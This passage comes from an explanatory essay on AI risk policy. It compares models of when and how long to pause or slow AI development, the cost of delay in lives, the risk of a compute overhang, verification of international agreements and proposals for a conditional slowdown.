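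How much they have to learn depends on the target. In Gan's scenario, the government limits the monthly danger and allows at most 12 months of delay, so that a rival can't take the lead. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The 18-month transition plus the year of delay gives the company 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, even 30 months is too little, and no policy can meet both limits.

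Gan then looks for a policy that works when safety research is only slightly more productive than that minimum. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development plan a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the plan needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. But customers get no service until the transition ends, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

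These numbers aren't evidence that delay works, because Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that pacing could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. As Gan says, nobody has measured that productivity. Still, in the model, funding safety research and slowing AI support each other, because each month of delay is more useful when the field is more productive. Grants made now would therefore increase the benefit of a later pause.

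Views also differ on when to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the transition is the most valuable, because the risk is greatest then and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. Gan points out that a late pause can't repair damage done before it starts. Which view is right depends, like the value of late safeguards, on how much of the danger comes early and can't be undone.

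### The costs and obstacles of slowing down

Delay has a cost in lives if advanced AI would cure diseases. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence but 1,400 if it goes well and stops ageing. If the risk of immediate death for everyone is *x*, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. When Bostrom lets the risk fall over time, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress makes it pointless, so the longest delays are best somewhere in between.

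The result depends heavily on counting only existing people. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, a loss Bostrom leaves to later work. He notes that his earlier paper found very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. The result also depends on life extension of more than a thousand years, for which there is no direct evidence. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Fist and colleagues make a more modest point about the harm of delay. They cite an estimate that a set of feasible medical technologies, such as better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. AI could help develop these technologies sooner, and a general slowdown might delay them.

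A long pause can also make the eventual transition more dangerous. If companies keep buying chips but can't use them for AI research, a large stock of computing power builds up. The AI Futures Project calls this stock "dry tinder", because progress could be extremely fast if the agreement to pause collapsed. A pause also delays better AI assistants for safety researchers, unless companies are still allowed to develop AI for that purpose.

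A policy to slow AI also has a lag. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require American companies to slow down with almost no preparation, which is plausible given how fast it switched off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An agreement with China would take longer, because each side would need to check what the other's data centres were doing without seeing its secrets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues report that no technology for such checks is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. They propose grants and prizes to speed up its development. Postponing the deadline by a decade may therefore depend on inducing the invention of this technology within a few years.

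Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments may do it badly. They propose a conditional slowdown, in which governments and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have a financial or other incentive to move people and computing power to safety research, to defences, or to spreading existing AI more widely. This would slow the most dangerous research and speed up the work meant to make it safe. Nobody has yet set the thresholds, and the Institute for Progress wants the government's AI testing centre to draft guidelines for them before they are needed.
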